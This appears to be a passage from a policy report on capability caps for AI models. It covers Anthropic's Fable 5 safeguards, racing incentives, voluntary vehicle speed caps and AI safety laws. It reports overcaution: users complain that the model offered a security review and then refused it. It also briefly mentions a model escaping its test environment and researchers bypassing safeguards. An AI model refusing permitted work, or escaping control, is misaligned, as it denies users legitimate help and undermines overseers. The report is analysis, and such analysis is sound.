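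Complaints that were clearly about the classifiers had begun in June. One person replied to ClaudeDevs that Fable had suggested a security review and then would not perform it. Another called the model "skittish". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable but thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

These are individual comments, and annoyed people are more likely to post. But Anthropic acknowledged on 12 June that many users found the safeguards too broad. Security workers are especially likely to trigger the safeguards because their requests can look like an attacker's.

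### Loosening the limits on biology

Anthropic made its largest concession to users on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses of biology in much more detail. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

The improvement mostly helped people with everyday questions. Fable could now help patients interpret lab results, explain biology to students and give doctors more support with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

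A better classifier cannot fully solve the professionals' problem, because the same request can be useful or dangerous depending on who makes it. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it is meant to stop. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning to make a poison could ask the same questions as the drug's developers, and would have good reason to call the work medical research.

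Anthropic has set up a trusted access programme that verifies life scientists and gives approved users models with more permissive biology safeguards. Researchers have to apply for this access, which is probably easier for a large drug company than for a student or a scientist without an institution.

The fallback had also improved by August. Blocked biology requests now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, so users whose requests were blocked by mistake got better answers than before. But a stronger fallback also gives malicious users more help. Anthropic justifies the change by saying that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable in biology, and the company has to check this again each time it upgrades the fallback.

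The current version, which Anthropic released on 9 November, keeps the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as available to all users, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer limits. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) confirms that only authorised organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

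Since June, the price has fallen from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Five months of complaints led Anthropic to change where it drew the boundary and whether users could see it, but the company still sells a capped version of its best model and reserves another version for vetted customers.

### ChatGPT users and the wrong model

OpenAI had faced a similar protest in September 2025, when it began testing a system that moved some sensitive or emotional ChatGPT conversations to a different model. Many of the people who complained were paying customers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a warm style, and objected to getting answers from another one. OpenAI replied that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

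OpenAI was sending these users' messages to newer models that were at least as capable and that it considered better at handling distress. The users complained mostly about choice and being treated as fragile, which resembles the reactance of drivers who dislike a car that overrules them. A fallback can therefore annoy people even when the company considers the substitute better.

Disclosure on request is also weaker than the notices Fable gives, because a user who does not suspect a switch has no reason to ask about one.

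### Where else users can go

Anthropic has reported how often fallbacks happen, but its announcements do not give the share of users who then took their question to another company's model. Without that figure, the Fable case cannot show how common substitution is. Complaints are a poor guide because some people complain but stay, and others leave without complaining.

The August update could show whether fallbacks drive people away. Biology users suddenly had far fewer of them, while programmers had no comparable change. If they do, use of Fable should have grown more among biology users than among programmers. Anthropic could check this in its own records, although it would not see which other models people had been using.

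Falling back to a weaker model should cause less substitution than refusing, because the user gets an answer immediately. Anthropic calls this a far better experience, and for a simple question it probably is. But one customer told ClaudeDevs that he would have asked Opus if he had wanted its answer. After each fallback, he had to stop the reply, select Fable again and retry. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now explains how to manage automatic switching.

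Some users can avoid the interruptions by choosing a different Anthropic model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the company kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, and that model's classifiers flag fewer requests than Fable's. A programmer who is tired of interruptions might prefer a slightly weaker model that finishes the job. Switching does not defeat the cap, because the user moves to a model with less dangerous abilities.

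Moving to an uncapped model matters more, but its effect on safety depends on who moves and what the other model can do. Anthropic loses money if a thousand chemistry teachers leave Fable for a competitor, but the public is no less safe. If one capable criminal switches and gets help as good as Fable would give without its cap, the cap has failed to prevent the misuse it was built to prevent. An accurate count of everyone who switched would therefore be a poor measure of the harm.

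Anthropic has started to take the alternatives into account when it judges bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores each bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A bypass scores low on the first measure if weaker models already offer the same help. Amazon's finding would score very low on that measure because Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration.

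Blocking a request prevents little harm if the user can get an equally good answer elsewhere in a few minutes, but it still inconveniences honest users just as much. A fixed cap therefore protects people less as freely available models improve.

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to control, and many people share versions altered to stop refusing requests. Download counts don't reliably measure how much people use these versions, because one person may download a model several times and one copy may serve thousands of users. Removing refusals does not give a model knowledge it never had, so the model's underlying ability still limits how dangerous it can be.

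Honest users can have good reasons to move to open models. Lambert wrote that Fable's hidden limit had galvanised his colleagues who build them, because they wanted AI they could trust, modify and control. A downloaded model can still give bad answers, but its developer cannot weaken it overnight, and a government cannot switch it off by giving a company an order. By the end of June 2026, Fable's customers had seen both happen, or nearly happen, within four days.

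The protection Fable's cap provides depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In June, Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws described in Amazon's report, but Anthropic considered that work well below what Mythos 5 could do. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on the CyberGym test, about two months after Fable's launch and four months after Mythos Preview.

One test is not enough to show that the two models were equally good at hacking, and if the testers ran Fable with its classifiers on, the cap may have lowered its score. In October, Moonshot still ranked its open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, behind the best closed models. The lag is probably longer for complete attacks than for finding flaws. But if open models need only a few months to catch up in finding flaws, a cap on a closed model can delay someone willing to switch by only roughly that long. Defenders with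 trusted access would have about the same time to find and repair the flaws first.

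## Whether makers keep a cap when rivals do not

Users can leave a capped model only if another developer offers one without the cap. Each developer therefore has to decide whether to keep its cap while its rivals decide the same thing. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple way to describe the temptation to drop the cap.

### A game with two makers

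Suppose two companies sell similar products, and each decides whether to cap its own. The invented scores below show how well one company does in each case, counting its profits and its losses from accidents.

| | Rival caps | Rival does not cap |
|---|---|---|
| Company caps | 3 | 0 |
| Company does not cap | 4 | 1 |

If the rival keeps its cap, the company can raise its score from 3 to 4 by dropping its own and winning over customers who want more speed or ability. If the rival has no cap, dropping the cap raises the company's score from 0 to 1, because it stops losing those customers. Either way, the company gains a point by dropping its cap. The rival has the same incentive, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both drop their caps and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept them.

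If a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any uncapped product, the bottom row falls from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, and keeping the cap becomes one point better whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would work, as long as companies expect it to be enforced. If regulators caught only 40% of offenders, a penalty of 2 would average 0.8 per offender, and both companies would still drop their caps.

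Companies that compete year after year can sometimes keep their caps without a penalty for dropping them. Suppose each of two companies keeps its cap until the other drops its own, and then drops its cap for good. A company that defects gains one point in the first year but loses two in every later year, since it gets 1 instead of 3. It gains nothing overall by defecting if it values each year's points at least a third as much as the previous year's. This works only if companies notice defection quickly and expect to go on competing. If one year's lead could settle the contest for ever, the threat of later retaliation would do little to deter defection.

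### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

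The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the teams settle at that level, or at complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more.

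When μ is 1, the most that a team can gain from skill equals the most it can gain from abandoning precautions. Two bitter rivals then choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for other cases with μ at 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
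|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely in such a race when there are more teams and when they are more hostile to one another. It is least likely when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble on skipping precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. By this logic, publishing test scores could make a race more dangerous. But secrecy has a drawback too, because rivals who hide their progress find it harder to trust one another or reach an agreement.

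The race doesn't always end badly, because rivals gain less by skimping on safety when skill matters more. If μ rises to 2, two bitter rivals take full precautions when neither knows its own capability or the other's. A cap is therefore easiest to keep when dropping it brings little advantage.

The model assumes a single race with a single winner, and leaves out customers, courts and governments. That makes it too pessimistic about ordinary AI products, because several companies sell similar ones at the same time and will release more next year. It is also too optimistic about misuse, because it assumes that a careless winner suffers the full harm of its own disaster. A chemical attack planned with a chatbot's help would mostly hurt people with no connection to the company.

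### Four caps that vehicle makers chose

Vehicle makers have faced a milder version of this choice. In four well-known cases, they limited speed or power although no law required it.

| Voluntary cap | How long it held | Who broke or avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| 250 km/h, German cars | Since the late 1980s, with growing exceptions | Porsche stayed out; BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Audi later sold faster versions |
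| 276 horsepower, cars sold in Japan | About 15 years, from 1989 to 2004 | Honda was the first to exceed it openly |
| 300 km/h, motorcycles | Since about 2000 among the largest makers | MV Agusta advertised a faster machine in 2007 |
| 180 km/h, Volvo cars | Since 2020 | Nobody, since Volvo acted alone |

The German limit was an informal understanding. Environmental campaigners wanted a general speed limit on the autobahn, and makers hoped that some restraint would help prevent one. From the mid-2000s, BMW and Mercedes-Benz charged customers extra to raise the limit on their sportiest models to about 300 km/h. The cap thus became partly a way to sell an upgrade, though most of their ordinary fast cars still stop at 250. All three companies sell far more cars than they did in the late 1980s. We can't tell from this what they would have sold without the cap, but it evidently did not ruin them.

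Japan's carmakers agreed to limit engine power when road deaths were rising and the government was worried about fast cars. They kept to the limit on paper, but testers often found that cars officially rated at the maximum of 276 horsepower produced considerably more. Makers also exported stronger versions, such as a Toyota Supra rated at 320 horsepower in the United States. By 2004, road deaths had fallen and foreign cars with much more power were on sale in Japan. The makers' association gave up the limit, and Honda launched a 300-horsepower Legend that autumn. Sports car sales in Japan had slumped during the 1990s, but the long economic downturn is a more likely cause than a limit that all the domestic makers shared.

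Motorcycle makers competed for the highest top speed until Suzuki's Hayabusa passed 300 km/h in 1999. The big Japanese makers and BMW then limited their motorcycles to about 299 km/h because they feared that European governments would ban or restrict faster ones. MV Agusta, a small Italian company, named a 2007 model after its claimed top speed of 312 km/h, but this didn't start a new race. Suzuki still limited the Hayabusa it launched in 2021, and the model had remained popular throughout.

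Volvo's speed cap is the best test of whether a maker can keep a cap when rivals do not, because no rival had promised to match it. The company sold about 705,000 cars in 2019, the year before the cap took effect, and a record of about 763,000 in 2024. The pandemic, a chip shortage and the growth of electric cars also affected those totals, but a record would have been unlikely if buyers had strongly objected to the cap. Renault announced the same limit in 2021, so a cap can spread without an agreement.

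These caps lasted longer than the two-maker game predicts because makers had little to gain by dropping them. Hardly any driver can use 250 km/h, and outside Germany almost nobody may legally exceed 180 km/h. A maker that dropped its cap could advertise a higher top speed and perhaps win a few enthusiasts. Because so few drivers could use the extra speed, the caps probably also prevented few deaths. A cap of 120 km/h would have saved more lives but lost far more sales, and none of these makers adopted one.

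### Promises that depend on rivals

AI developers have more to lose from a cap than vehicle makers do, because customers buy a model for its ability and use that ability every day. Two leading companies have safety policies that take rivals' behaviour into account.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified the safeguards.

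OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

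The argument for the clause, which also guided Moonshot's cap on Kimi K3.1 Pro, is that a cap prevents little harm once an equally capable model is available without one. The danger is that the clause lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a rival releases a comparable model at 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4 and still keep its promise to be more protective. If every developer had the same clause, none would weaken its safeguards first, but one developer without it could do so and lead the rest to follow.

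The condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, but OpenAI writes the rules and judges the risk itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 as its new model, Astra, approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, which a less careful rival could avoid.

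OpenAI loosened its rules, but it also took precautions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level, the first to reach it, and said it needed stronger safeguards.

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, except in an extreme emergency. In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what rivals do. The policy now separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and makes any delay depend largely on Anthropic having a significant lead.

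A company with a clear lead can wait without falling behind, so it might keep a promise to wait while it is ahead. Such a promise is least useful when the race is close, because two developers who are level can each truthfully say that they have no lead to give up.

### Anthropic's delay and release pause

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

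Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The release pause is much closer to a capability cap than the training delay is, because it keeps an existing ability from customers. Amodei's essay gives no end date for the release pause.

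Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he reports that the group's modelling suggests the training delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

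A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments, so the next model may start later but train better. A delay that slows every round of research does more. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60–90 days at first. Lifland gives median estimates for both:

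| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These forecasts are very uncertain, and the second row assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. They also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth more than the forecast 2–3 days, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's classifiers.

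Some people doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. A false claim could be riskier still now that outside evaluators have access to Anthropic's models similar to employees'. There is also evidence that the company gave something up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

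Investors did not seem worried. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours about a breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend. But a rise hardly looks like the score of 0 that a company gets in the game for capping alone. Investors may have thought the delay was good for the company's reputation, or too short to matter.

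A third commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why a company that fears AI might still refuse to stop completely. Suppose it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads the race and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. This reasoning holds if the company's estimates are right, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, they will all keep racing and feel justified.

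### The antitrust suit

The obvious way out of the game is for rivals to agree to slow down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed this with staff in September. On 12 September, Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

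Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

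American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer, but each may do so independently. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The dispute is over whether four executives who publicly supported the same idea on the same day made an agreement or merely shared an opinion.

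If AI companies did agree on a cap, a safety motive might not protect the agreement from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members could refuse to compete on price because competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Amodei evidently anticipated this problem, because his September essay asked the government to mediate talks between AI companies, or at least enable them.

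The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argues that "private self-serving agreements" are themselves a danger. The worry is fair, because companies could use safety as an excuse to spend less on improving their products. But the plaintiffs' alternative, in which each company restrains itself alone, fails in the two-maker game. The German and Japanese car makers relied on the kind of understanding that the plaintiffs are challenging.

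### Reasons to keep a cap alone

A developer may still keep its cap if doing so protects it from a loss or brings some reward. In the game, a benefit of either kind worth more than one point has the same effect as the penalty.

Liability is one such incentive. If a company fails to take reasonable care and its model helps someone cause harm, the victims may sue. Amodei wants to preserve this threat, and argues that merely obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. He also thinks liability is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because the incentives are misaligned.

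A developer's liability can be less than the harm its model causes, partly because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $100 million. Victims would also have to show that the model made a difference, which is difficult if an open-weight model could have given the same help. Liability therefore gives developers more reason to prevent frequent, traceable harms, such as fraud, than to prevent a rare catastrophe.

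Concern for customers' trust can lead a company to keep a cap or to drop it. Altman said that putting more effort into safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Yet Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the two companies' promises to slow down alarmed some start-ups that build on their models. A business might pay more for a model that will not leak its files or damage its systems, but it has less reason to pay for a cap that protects strangers from a biological weapon, particularly if the cap sometimes blocks its own work.

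Amodei thinks reputation helps most in hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This effect seems plausible where companies compete for a few hundred scarce researchers who care about safety. Mowshowitz points out that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them in order to fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws rivals into two races, one towards better safety and one towards more powerful AI.

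Fear of regulation helped to produce three of the four voluntary caps on road vehicles, more than any other motive. AI companies also have reason to fear regulation. Johnson describes a backlash against AI in the November 2026 elections and reports that the Democratic leader in the House had promised to make regulation a priority. But one reckless developer could provoke a law that applies to every company, and each company would prefer that the others show restraint. Foreign developers of open-weight models have less to fear from Congress. Japan's power limit also shows that a cap can lapse once the pressure behind it fades.

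A company that would prefer a cap on everyone, but would lose too much ground to rivals if it were the only one capped, has good reason to ask for a law. Amodei's call for compulsory testing and waiting periods fits this pattern, as did the large American trucking companies' request for compulsory speed limiters.

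## How law and lobbying bear on AI caps

The main laws on catastrophic risks from AI require developers to assess what could go wrong with a model, decide what to do about it and keep to that decision. They do not set a cap themselves, whereas European law requires trucks to have a governor set at 90 km/h. If truck law worked like these AI laws, each trucking company could choose its own top speed, as long as it explained the choice and kept to it.

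If a rule requires only a risk assessment, a company can comply by writing a careful document and still choose a weak safeguard. Requiring a particular safeguard prevents this, but only if legislators know which one works, and with AI that changes quickly. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of the launch, whereas the EU took about three years after proposing speed assistance to settle its technical rules.

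### The rules as of December 2026

| Rule | Who decides | What triggers action | Penalty | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the developer's duties, or serious concern about a model's risks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw the model | A risk assessment and some way of reducing the risks; the Commission can then demand a safeguard |
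| California's SB 53 | The state's Attorney General, through the courts | Failing to publish, report or follow the company's own plan; false statements | Up to $1 million per violation | A risk assessment |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The Attorney General and the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | A risk assessment |
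| White House Accord | The companies themselves | Nothing automatic | None | Audits, and safety controls that each company chooses |

The EU has the widest powers. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can tell the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.

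The AI Act therefore requires developers to assess risks, but it also lets the Commission require safeguards for individual models. The Commission could demand a biology classifier for a model that lacked one, even though the Act does not require classifiers for all models. If a developer with a turnover of €10 billion refused, it could face a fine of up to €300 million.

California's law has no equivalent power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model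 giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable but doesn't set a standard for how good its safeguards must be. If a developer's framework states that a classifier will screen every biology question and the developer quietly turns the classifier off, the Attorney General can sue. The developer can legally drop the classifier by changing the framework and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore discourages developers from abandoning safeguards secretly much more than from abandoning them openly.

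The penalty is also small for the companies the law covers. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* limits it to $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion earns in under an hour. A fine of this size would rarely outweigh what a company gains by dropping a capability cap, though a public lawsuit might hurt the company more by damaging its reputation.

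Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But most kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. A bypass of a model's safeguards that hurts no one, like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, would not qualify.

Under an exemption in SB 53, a developer may disregard the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a chemistry textbook or another source that is not a foundation model. The developer cannot leave a danger out of its assessment just because a rival's chatbot already offers the same help.

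New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds for large developers, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Unlike California's law, it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department could therefore make the requirements more specific without waiting for the legislature.

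At the federal level, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" here is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord originally contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December with a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

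| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a timetable for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check whether it is complying |

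Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report two years later and still have kept its promise. The accord also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer of open-weight models. It may still matter as a first step, because the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

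In June the US government restricted Fable 5 through export controls. The Institute for Law & AI describes this as "a de facto licensing regime" and as a reason for Congress to write a proper law. Antitrust law, by contrast, could forbid a cap that rivals adopt by agreement, as the subscribers suing four AI companies allege.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly enacted a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed both SB 1047 and the speed-warning bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed them in the same month.

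AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to Wiener, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Meta and Google also objected. Anthropic at first offered support only if Wiener amended the bill, and it wanted less enforcement before harm occurred. After he made many of its changes, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

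Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure instead, and legislators weakened it further before it passed. An official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | Not required |
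| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

Even then, two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet would oppose it unless legislators made more changes. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

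Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety work. This is the same logic as in the two-maker game. The law also required few changes from Anthropic itself, which describes much of its compliance framework as an evolution of what it had done for years.

The same thing happened in other states. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It concludes that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. Such laws can still keep a careful company from lowering its standards and force a careless one to publish its plans, but they are unlikely to impose a cap that no company would have chosen for itself.

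New York's law also became milder. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer's first violation can cost it up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Her objection would explain clearer definitions but not lower fines, so the lower fines probably came from the wish to match California.

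In Massachusetts, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed again. Anthropic praised the state senate's AI safety bill for setting a higher standard while letting innovation continue. OpenAI objected to the bill's wording on AI and suggested a requirement like one in an Illinois bill, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports. That request is milder than opposing all regulation, and it would spare a company from following a different law in each state.

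The companies and their investors also put money into the 2026 elections. In February, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First, which backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. A political committee called Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The gap between the two sides' total spending may have been smaller, because the $125 million is a committee's plan for the whole year and the $20 million is one company's donation.

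### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for stronger federal powers than any American law provides. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that poses catastrophic risks. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) suggests letting an agency fine developers, block their new releases until they correct a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The rules would cover large developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

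Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). President Trump wanted Congress to override them.

The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was much more cautious. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model was dangerous before blocking it. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. It would also have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the department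 within 72 hours.

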